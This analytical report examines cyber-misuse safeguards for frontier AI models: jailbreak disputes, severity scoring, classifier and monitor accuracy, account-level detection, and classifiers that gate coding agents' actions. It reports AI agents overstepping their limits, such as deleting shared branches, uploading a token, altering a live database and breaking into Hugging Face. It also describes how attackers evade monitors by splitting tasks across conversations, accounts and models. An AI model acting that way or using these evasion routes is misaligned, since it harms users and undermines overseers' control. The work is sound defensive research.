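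The claim that everything stayed within the safety margin is also debatable. Anthropic's policy lists writing exploits as high-risk dual use, a category that Fable 5 should block for its own sake rather than as a precaution. A short demonstration of a simple flaw is far from a weapon, but it seems closer to high-risk dual use than to routine maintenance.

A separate dispute began before the shutdown, when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 soon after its release and published screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that he had only bypassed the model's trained refusals, which does not disable the separate classifiers. It added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information.

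That reply depends on Anthropic's demanding definition of a true jailbreak, which has to get past the core safeguards and also give real help with something dangerous. Many researchers use the word for any prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. By that definition, the Amazon researchers had found one, and Pliny probably had too. Anthropic's definition is more useful for deciding whether to withdraw a product, but the broader one is more useful for finding weaknesses early, because a harmless jailbreak can reveal a flaw that a later attacker could build on.

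CNAS (2026), a US think tank, argues that the government should judge a jailbreak by the degree of risk it poses, and needs a predictable, institutionalised process for doing so. Anthropic objected to the directive on similar grounds. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

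As Quartz (2026) reported, Anthropic concluded from the episode that the industry has no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. It drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale uses four criteria to place a jailbreak at one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

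| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker public models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn it into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
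| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can then use judgement to raise the level, for instance if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but can never lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity.

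If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, however broad, easy or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but today it would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, the Amazon bypass would presumably rate zero on Anthropic's evidence, and the company would not have needed to suspend anything.

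The rule makes sense as a measure of the harm that one jailbreak adds, but it works less well when several developers use it. If each compares its failures with what rival models already allow, every weak safeguard in the industry lowers the severity rating of the next failure, and the total help available to attackers can grow without any jailbreak being rated highly. The rule also has the same problem as Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, because a powerful technique may be rated zero if its finder demonstrates it on an easy target.

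Another problem is that a developer would rate its own failures. After June 2026, Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to prefer low ratings, because a high one could take a product off the market. The developer would choose which weaker models to use for comparison and how hard to push them. It also holds the logs and the unprotected version of the model, so outsiders would struggle to check its ratings. The partners do not solve this, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer Claude through their own cloud services and also lose business when Anthropic suspends it.

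Some features of the proposal reduce the danger. The ban on lowering a score limits the most obvious form of abuse. Anthropic has also published the criteria, invited criticism, opened a programme for jailbreak reports on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, and promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards. A stronger remedy would be to let a body such as CAISI or the AI Security Institute assign the rating, or at least publish its own beside the developer's.

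When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The rating matters here because the statement would still be true if someone had found a high-severity one.

### Fable 5.1 and the line between source code and binaries

The August revision of the biology classifier cut blocks by about 85 per cent, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The cyber policy changed on 1 September with Claude Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, all users may now ask it to find vulnerabilities in source code, but it still blocks requests to find them in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that computers run.

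Anthropic reasons that the people who maintain a program usually have its source code, whereas attackers often have only the compiled program. The type of file is therefore a rough sign of who is asking. Because it is visible in the exchange, a classifier can apply this test much more easily than one that depends on whether other models could have found the same flaw.

In June, the government shut down Fable 5 over a technique that got it to find vulnerabilities in code. By September, the change let anyone ask Fable 5's successor to do this directly. Anthropic's policy even permits some inputs that demonstrate a vulnerability, as long as they aren't working exploits.

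The distinction between source code and binaries also leads to both kinds of error, blocking some legitimate requests and allowing some harmful ones. Suppose a water utility runs its pumping stations with a program from a vendor that closed ten years ago, and it never received the source code. Before connecting the stations to the office network, an engineer wants to know whether the program has flaws that an intruder could use. Nobody else will look for them, since no vendor is left to issue a patch. Fable 5.1 would block her request because the program is a binary, and perhaps also because she is asking for a security assessment of an industrial control system.

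Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to search binaries. The engineer could apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted users looser cyber safeguards. In September, the programme offered Claude Opus 5, a newer general model, and Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, would follow soon. Without verification, her request would fall back to Opus 4.8, which is less capable and may also decline. Claude Security, a product based on Mythos 5.1, would be of little use to her because it scans codebases for vulnerabilities and she has no codebase.

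An attacker, however, may be able to get source code easily, because much of the software that runs the internet is open source. Anyone can download it and ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws. Anthropic accepts this because it believes defenders gain more than attackers when flaws are found, and because the classifiers should still block the next step, writing an exploit.

Anthropic also kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5.1, although Opus 5 was available. It does not explain the choice, but falling back to Opus 5 would have given users much more help with writing exploits. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 produced working exploits in 52 per cent of attempts, compared with 9 per cent for Opus 4.8.

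### How well Fable 5.1's classifiers work

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful examples from the prohibited and high-risk categories, meaning they flagged essentially all of them. A score that high shows little about where the classifiers would fail, and the test does not measure resistance to jailbreaks.

To test vulnerability searches, Anthropic had a language model sort real requests that its monitoring probes had flagged. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer defensive searches than Fable 5 and did about as well as Opus 5. It also blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. The vulnerability test left out requests that the probes missed. If Fable 5.1's own probe tends to miss the same requests, the results overstate its performance.

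Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safety margin is wider than it would like, because the model is better at hacking than its predecessor. The company expects far fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but still more than Opus 5 has.

Anthropic reran its automated attacker to test resistance to jailbreaks, with changes that included a revised set of tasks and eight runs per model. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. This result is not directly comparable with the 5 per cent measured in June, because the tasks differ. Most of the new tasks involve ransomware, data theft, known software flaws, remote control of compromised machines and programs that copy themselves. The list again omits industrial equipment.

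Outside testers had little success. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan obtained useful information for 2 of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. On 24 files with known vulnerabilities, it got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws but not to write a working exploit.

The most informative test came from Trajectory Labs, whose testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Their task was to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities, and they never succeeded with Fable 5.1 alone. They reported 11 possible breaks, one of which Anthropic judged to be permitted patching work. In the other ten, the testers split the task into requests that the policy allows, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a small utility, and never showed Fable 5.1 the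 target or the goal. Six of these ten produced no exploit, and in the other four, a weaker model without the same safeguards supplied the decisive steps.

Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved similar results without Fable 5.1's help, which would mean the testers gained little from using it, but the company does not report having tested this. If Anthropic is wrong, an attacker can get a model with strong safeguards to do the difficult parts of an operation, as long as each part looks harmless, and then combine them elsewhere. In one of the four cases, the testers split the parts across new conversations, so no single conversation contained the evidence a classifier would have needed.

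## Detecting patterns across requests and accounts

When someone splits an attack across separate conversations, a developer can recognise it only by linking those conversations. OpenAI has described its attempts to do this in some detail. These attempts began in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. By September they covered GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI places at the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

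OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the most serious cyber risks are best assessed as "operations or campaigns, rather than discrete actions". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that a campaign can span several accounts, products and tools. One of the three catastrophes OpenAI plans for is the disruption of industrial control systems and other critical infrastructure.

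### From refusal to the account record

The first layer is trained refusal. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sorted cyber requests into three classes. The model should help fully with low-risk dual-use work, give only the safer part of an answer on high-risk dual-use work such as large-scale scanning, and refuse harmful actions against other people's systems, such as stealing credentials.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacker models had written the prompts specifically to defeat GPT models, so the older model's low score is a poor guide to how it handles ordinary traffic. The weakness of refusals as a layer of defence is that the model may not refuse when a prompt misrepresents the purpose of the work.

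The second layer, a conversation monitor, is a separate system that reads prompts, tool calls and outputs, so it can catch what the model does after a jailbreak gets it to comply. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a language model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner assigns it to a class. In March, OpenAI extended this approach to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

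OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company added activation probes for two of the three GPT-5.6 models. When a probe is triggered, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check assesses whether the answer is harmful, then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

The table gives the conversation monitor's published recall (the share of prohibited content it flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct).

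| Model | What OpenAI tested | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Fast classifier, recognising any cybersecurity content | Over 90% | Not given |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Safety reasoner, prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Safety reasoner, answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | Whole cascade, prompts | 74.9% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 | Whole cascade, answers | 79.8% | Not given |
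| GPT-5.6 | Whole cascade, overall | 80.6% | Not given |

The two models' figures are not comparable, because the first set measures the reasoner alone and the second measures the whole cascade on different examples. A precision of 24.1 per cent means about three of every four flagged answers were not prohibited. OpenAI chose this balance so that the monitor would miss fewer attacks. It also filled the test with borderline cases and jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor, so precision on real traffic could be quite different. It could be higher because most traffic is easier to judge, or lower because attacks are much rarer.

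OpenAI has not published a flag rate. It expected its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex to affect "a very small portion of traffic". It said the safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Readers can't convert that increase into a rate without a baseline, and it could come from a lower threshold rather than a better classifier.

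The third layer responds to a flag by rerouting requests to the less capable GPT-5.2, and does no detection itself. At first, this could apply to a whole account, which regained the stronger model only by joining a programme for verified users. OpenAI said at the time that it planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases. With GPT-5.6, the system blocks a high-risk answer and offers the user a retry on a weaker model. One advantage of both arrangements over a ban is that the user keeps working, so the system can monitor their next requests.

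Only the fourth layer uses an account's history. OpenAI first used "strikes", which accumulate when the safety reasoner flags sessions, and had experts review the worst cases. By GPT-5.6, it had added automated systems that look for patterns across conversations "that would not be clear from any single moment". Repeated attempts to chain exploits together, for example, can count against an account. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to verify their identity, remove access to the most capable models, or suspend the account.

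With Astra, an account's history also changes the model's behaviour. If OpenAI considers an account high-risk, Astra refuses most of the dual-use work that it would do for other users, and the monitor reads more context before deciding. A request that would be acceptable from a new user can therefore fail because of the user's earlier requests.

### How much the account record can catch

OpenAI relied on the account record when it released GPT-5.3-Codex with known weaknesses. Testers had spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the safety reasoner and had found six complete ones. In a second exercise, other testers spent 2,151 hours and found 132 cases that the reasoner failed to block. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because anyone who jailbroke the model would still face detection and enforcement.

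Detecting patterns across an account's requests works well against attacks that take many attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex that produced a prohibited answer on 77.8 per cent of test requests when it could try each one up to 200 times. An attacker who needs dozens of attempts is likely to trigger dozens of flags, which make the account easy to find.

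The argument is weaker when a jailbreak evades the safety reasoner, because the reasoner issues the strikes and so none is recorded. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its pre-launch tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours, and some worked through long agentic tasks. Its testers had help that real attackers lack, including the policy's exact wording and access to the reasoner's deliberations. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks it learned of, but it reports that the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

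A strike count also cannot catch a user who never sets off an alarm. To catch such a user, a system has to add up evidence from requests it allowed.

### Ten requests, none of them blocked

One standard way to combine weak evidence uses likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio compares how often attackers make a certain request with how often legitimate users do. If attackers make it eight times as often, the ratio is 8. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 points towards a legitimate user. Ratios from independent requests multiply, so their logarithms add:

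*S* = Σ log₁₀ [ *P*(*xᵢ* | attacker) / *P*(*xᵢ* | legitimate user) ]

Here *xᵢ* is the *i*th request and *S* is the account's running total. Suppose a monitor blocks any single request with a ratio of 20 or more (a base-10 logarithm of 1.30) and sends an account for review when *S* reaches 3, which is a combined ratio of 1,000 to 1. The ten requests below and their ratios are invented.

| | Request | Ratio | Logarithm | Running total |
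|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain what control equipment water utilities use | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | List the computers on an internal network | 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Say which ones connect to industrial equipment | 3 | 0.48 | 1.08 |
| 4 | Repair a script that crashes on long files | 1 | 0.00 | 1.08 |
| 5 | Summarise the manual for a vendor's login page | 2 | 0.30 | 1.38 |
| 6 | Write a program that tries passwords on that page | 8 | 0.90 | 2.28 |
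| 7 | Draft a memo to the utility's managers about weak passwords | 0.5 | −0.30 | 1.98 |
| 8 | Sort login details found in other files | 4 | 0.60 | 2.58 |
| 9 | Make the program attract less attention | 5 | 0.70 | 3.28 |
| 10 | Schedule it to run overnight | 2 | 0.30 | 3.58 |

The sixth request is the most suspicious, but its score of 0.90 is well below the blocking threshold of 1.30. The account's total still crosses the review threshold at the ninth request. The seventh request lowers the total because it involves a memo, which an intruder has little use for.

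A total of 3.58 means that this history is about 3,800 times as likely from an attacker as from a legitimate user. The probability that the user is an attacker also depends on how common attackers are. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, the probability for this account is about 28 per cent. At that rate, most accounts with the same total would belong to legitimate users, which is a good reason to send them to a reviewer instead of banning them automatically.

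### When the same evidence counts twice

Adding logarithms is correct only if the requests are independent within each group of users, legitimate users and attackers. Within each group, someone who has made one of these requests must be no more likely than anyone else to make the others. Real requests rarely meet this condition, because people work on projects that lead them to make several related requests.

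In an extreme case, a coding agent sends a request with a ratio of 2, the connection fails, and the agent resends it nine times. The repeats add no evidence, so the total should stay at 0.30. A system that treats the requests as independent adds 0.30 for each one, reaches 3.01, and sends the account to review.

The table has a subtler version of the same problem. Requests 8, 9 and 10 look suspicious because few ordinary users make them. But a professional contracted to test a utility's passwords, who has therefore made request 6, will quite often make the other three too. Suppose that, among people who have already made request 6, attackers make each of the later three only 1.25 times as often as legitimate testers do. Each then adds about 0.10, so the final total is 2.27 instead of 3.58 and the tester stays below the threshold.

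OpenAI's recall figures suggest that its monitor's errors are correlated too. For GPT-5.6, the cascade missed 25.1 per cent of prohibited prompts, 20.2 per cent of prohibited answers and 19.4 per cent of cases overall. If a case counts as missed overall only when both checks fail, independent errors would have produced an overall miss rate of only about 5 per cent. Reading the answer as well as the prompt helped much less than the separate figures imply, presumably because both checks missed the same difficult cases.

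A developer can reduce double counting by ignoring retries, limiting how much one project can add to the total, or training a classifier on whole account histories so that it learns which requests normally go together. The last method needs many examples of real attacks, which are scarce. OpenAI does not disclose how it combines signals or where it sets its thresholds. Some secrecy is reasonable because an attacker could use these details, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the system double-counts honest testers' work.

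### What a verified identity changes

Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI now also calls Daybreak access, is the company's programme for security professionals. Individuals verify their identity, and organisations apply for their teams. Supported work includes penetration testing, reverse-engineering malware and searching for vulnerabilities.

Verification changes how likely a user is to be an attacker before the system considers their requests, but leaves the evidence in those requests unchanged. If only one verified account in a million belongs to an attacker, instead of one in 10,000, the total of 3.58 in the example gives a probability of about 0.4 per cent that the user is an attacker, instead of 28 per cent. To act at the same level of suspicion as before, the system would have to raise the account threshold from 3 to 5.

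Under its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of test tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that a flaw is usable. It completed 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue, a setting for trusted users. For authorised attack exercises, the share rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent even with Daybreak Blue, so the setting seems to allow particular kinds of work and leave the other restrictions in place.

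Monitoring continues for trusted users, who can lose their access if they repeatedly seek help with harmful actions. This matters because attackers have reason to steal trusted accounts. OpenAI lists compromised accounts and work outside an approved scope among the programme's dangers, and it requires individuals to turn on Advanced Account Security, a stricter login protection, before they can use Daybreak Blue. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* quotes the company's warning that models with reduced safeguards "carry risks beyond standard model usage".

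One objection to Trusted Access is privacy. OpenAI uses an outside vendor to verify identities, so users must trust two companies with personal details, and each account then links a real name to a record of sensitive security work. Some researchers publish under pseudonyms for good reason, especially where the law on hacking is unclear.

Delay is also a problem. OpenAI is opening Astra's looser settings in phases, starting with a limited set of organisations. An engineer who finds an intruder in a pumping station's network needs help that night and may not have thought to apply beforehand.

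Access is also unequal. Under the original arrangement, businesses applied through their OpenAI representative, which suits a large software company better than a town's water department. OpenAI restricts access for high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions. These limits may well keep out some attackers, but they exclude honest defenders who live there too.

OpenAI conceded some of this in February, when it wrote that Trusted Access may not suit everyone and that it wanted very few users to need it. The promised move to request-level checks would help people whose accounts had lost access over a few mistaken flags, but it would do less for those whose everyday work is high-risk dual use. Without verification, they get a weaker model or a refusal.

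### Keeping the traffic for 30 days

Anthropic retains traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, which gives it another way to find attacks spread over many requests. It can return to exchanges that looked harmless and read them together, or run a newer classifier over them. A running total doesn't allow this, because it preserves only a number based on what the classifier could recognise at the time.

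Searching across requests and accounts is especially useful after a tip. If an investigator finds an attacker's tool on a victim's server, the developer can search recent traffic for the conversation in which a model wrote the tool, then look for other accounts that asked for something similar. This works even if none of those conversations were flagged earlier.

Thirty days is too short a window for some attacks. The campaign that reached the Monterrey water utility ran from December to February, so a 30-day archive would never have covered all of it at once. The archive also creates a security risk. A utility that uses a model to repair its network may paste in equipment lists, addresses and configuration files, and anyone who broke into the archive could read them.

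When OpenAI extended its monitoring for Astra, it kept its Zero Data Retention commitments, under which it does not store certain customers' traffic. As a result, it cannot always explain in detail why it paused or ended a conversation. An investigator would also have little data for reconstructing an attack campaign from such a customer's account.

### Attacks that no single account contains

All these methods depend on knowing which requests belong together. If two accounts each made five of the ten requests in the example, their totals would be 1.38 and 2.20, and neither would reach 3. The system would have to link the accounts before it could add up the same evidence. OpenAI admits that a banned user might return under a new identity and that its verification vendor might make mistakes.

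Even requests from one customer can be hard to link. In some uses of OpenAI's API, requests arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. Astra's monitor for unauthorised agent behaviour still checks these requests, but it cannot link them into one sequence or automatically pause the conversation.

Work spread across several developers, as in Monterrey, is even harder to detect because each developer holds only part of the evidence. Developers could share the identifiers of accounts they have banned, but this would mean exchanging information about customers, some of whom would be innocent.

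Shared accounts create the opposite problem, because one record can mix many users. Suppose 200 engineers at a company use a model through the same account, each for 25 sessions a month, and the monitor wrongly flags one session in 1,000. The account would collect an average of five false flags a month. A system that counted flags might suspend all 200 engineers, while one that averaged them could miss a single intruder. OpenAI lets business customers attach a separate identifier to each user's traffic, but this is optional and works only if the customer assigns the identifiers honestly.

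OpenAI calls the danger of splitting a campaign into many low-risk steps "under-studied". It argues more broadly that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so safeguards only have to break the chain at one point. This argument is reasonable when every step of an attack needs the model, but less reassuring when the attacker can do some steps by hand or with another company's model, because the safeguards then have fewer chances to intervene.

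The other limit is speed, because every false positive adds to the queue for automated or human review. OpenAI acknowledges that this can delay the discovery of real attackers. At the precision measured for answers from GPT-5.3-Codex, reviewers would examine about four flagged answers for each prohibited one. OpenAI's descriptions of its enforcement process do not give the usual time between a first flag and a suspension.

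In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about it until a week later. This delay is the nearest published figure for how long a customer's attack might go unnoticed, but it is only a rough indication because OpenAI's monitoring of its agents is separate from the system that monitors customers. The company has since added more monitoring of its agents.

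If either developer had connected the December requests and suspended the accounts, even after a week's delay, it might have disrupted the Mexican campaign before the attacker reached the water utility in January. That would probably have been too late for the first victims.

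## Monitoring what an AI agent does

Account records are of little use when the user is honest and the agent goes too far on its own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three such incidents from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Anthropic says all three agents were overeager and took initiative the user had not intended.

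Claude Code's original safeguard was to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93 per cent of these prompts, and Anthropic found that people stopped paying close attention to them. Some users turned the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), published in March, introduced a middle option in which a classifier, instead of the user, judges the riskier actions before they run.

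### What the classifier sees

The classifier does not check tools that only read or search files, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later. It checks all other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the creation of subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task). Users can exempt particular commands, but auto mode suspends any exemption so broad that it would let the agent run arbitrary code.

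The classifier is a general language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from written instructions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent has written, because an agent can give a persuasive but false reason for an action, such as a claim that the user has already approved it. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls to guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

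Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When it also read the agent's explanations and the tool results, it did worse on a test of overeager actions. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Removing the results hides useful evidence from the classifier. If an agent proposes to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. The agent still reads the results, so a separate probe scans them first and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent.

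### Rules, exceptions and consent

The classifier first compares an action with more than twenty default block rules. Some cover destroying data or sending it outside the organisation. Others cover using credentials the agent happened to find and weakening security, for example by turning off logs. The rules that matter most for shared computing infrastructure prohibit skipping code review, deploying software to production without a request, and changing shared resources or jobs the agent did not create.

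If a rule matches, the classifier checks for an exception. The default exceptions are narrow and include installing software packages that the project already lists and uploading ("pushing") code to the repository branch the agent is working on. Finally, the classifier checks whether the user authorised the action. The user's request sets what the agent may do, and anything the agent adds on its own initiative counts as unauthorised.

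Suppose the engineer with the faulty pump has told her agent to find the cause and fix it. The agent discovers that a monitoring program on a shared server keeps crashing, and proposes installing a new version there. When a safety check fails, it proposes repeating the installation with the check turned off. The classifier should block this action because it matches a block rule and no exception. The engineer's request for a repair does not give the agent permission to skip a check on a server that other people use.

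The classifier is supposed to judge what a command would do, no matter how the agent packages it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the script's contents. It treats a chain of commands as a single action.

Auto mode treats the user's messages as authorisation, so it protects users from their agents much better than it protects other people from users. Stopping an intruder like the one in Monterrey would still depend on the separate classifiers for cyber misuse. By August, Anthropic had added "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, even at the user's request, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. But users can leave auto mode or run a denied command themselves.

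### Two stages and what follows a block

The first stage answers with a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows an action, the action runs. If it flags one, the same model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. The second stage can reuse nearly all of the first stage's calculations because only the final instruction changes.

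The session continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running unattended, the system ends the process.

The classifier makes two extra checks when an agent delegates work to a subagent. It checks the task before the handover, because the subagent treats the main agent's instruction as if it came from the user and would take an unauthorised task to be authorised. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews all of its actions in case planted text hijacked it. A flag at that point only adds a warning to the results, which is a rather mild response given that the subagent may already have changed something.

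### What the tests found

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to an unauthorised destination.

| Test | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
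| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

As in any cascade, the second stage receives only the actions the first stage flagged, so it can release those but cannot block any others. Of the 10,000 real actions, the first stage flagged about 850 and the second released about 810, leaving roughly 40 wrongly blocked.

The same process can release dangerous actions too. If the first stage misses a share *m*₁ of them, and the second wrongly releases a share *m*₂ of those it receives, the share that gets through is

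*M* = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) · *m*₂

For the overeager actions, *m*₁ is 6.6 per cent and *M* is 17 per cent, so *m*₂ is about 11 per cent. The second stage corrected about 95 per cent of the first stage's wrongful flags, but it also released about 11 per cent of the overeager actions and 4 per cent of the exfiltration attempts that the first stage had caught.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might have treated "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The problem seems inherent to the task, since people seldom list everything a request allows.

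Fifty-two cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. If the classifier missed 9 of them, which is 17.3 per cent, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 30 per cent. The first stage's 6.6 per cent does not match a whole number of cases, since 3 of 52 is 5.8 per cent and 4 is 7.7 per cent. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but it does not explain the figure in its post.

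The cases also came only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier might also find harder to detect. The exfiltration test is much larger, but its attempts are synthetic.

### How small error rates accumulate

If the classifier wrongly blocks each harmless action with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in *n* actions is

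1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At the published rate of 0.4 per cent, a developer whose agent takes 200 checked actions a day should expect at least one wrongful block on about 55 per cent of days (1 − 0.996^200). With the first stage alone, the developer would average 17 wrongful blocks a day and almost never have a day without one.

Wrongful blocks are tolerable because the agent can usually carry on after one. But they also count toward the limits that stop a runaway agent. An agent that took 5,000 checked actions in one session would be wrongly blocked 20 times on average, which is enough to stop it even if it had done nothing wrong.

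Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, published by Anthropic, reports that about 10 per cent of session transcripts since mid-May at Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, included a denial. The article presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It might be, but by the same formula, harmless sessions of only 26 checked actions would produce the same figure at a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent. Someone would have to read the denials to find out which explanation is right.

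Misses accumulate in the same way. Suppose an agent keeps proposing dangerous actions, each with an independent 17 per cent chance of being missed. The chance that at least one runs before three blocks in a row stop the agent is 1 − 0.83³, or 43 per cent. The limit of three blocks therefore offers less protection against a persistent agent than it might appear to, although an agent that has just been told why an action was blocked will often choose something safer.

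### Compared with human approval

In its March post, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts and arguably a step backwards for people who checked every action carefully. By August it had evidence that few people check that carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked through a coding session with ordinary permission prompts. The researchers replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent).

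The testers became less careful during a session, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. However, they were working in a test environment and had less to lose than an engineer whose own servers are at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study mainly measured whether people still read the prompts. It is weaker evidence about doubtful cases, which depend on what the user meant.

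Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval, and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety systems may also flag milder problems in one mode than in the other, which would change the percentages even if both modes were equally safe.

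Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

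Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier, because an average of only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded when recent Claude models ran without it. The test is more informative about the equivalent monitor in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The monitor cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about two-thirds, from 19.03 per cent with full access to 5.83 per cent. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since released a newer version of its monitor.

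On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An engineer at Gusto who otherwise relies on auto mode told Vorwerck that he switches out of it and checks every tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure.

### The Codex reviewer and its July fault

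OpenAI's monitor, Auto-review, works with a sandbox that limits which files and networks the agent Codex can reach. According to *Auto-review*, commands allowed inside the sandbox run without review. When Codex requests an action beyond those limits, a second agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the action's likely effect, then approves or refuses it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the division of work with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 and the reviewer handled the other 720, refusing seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

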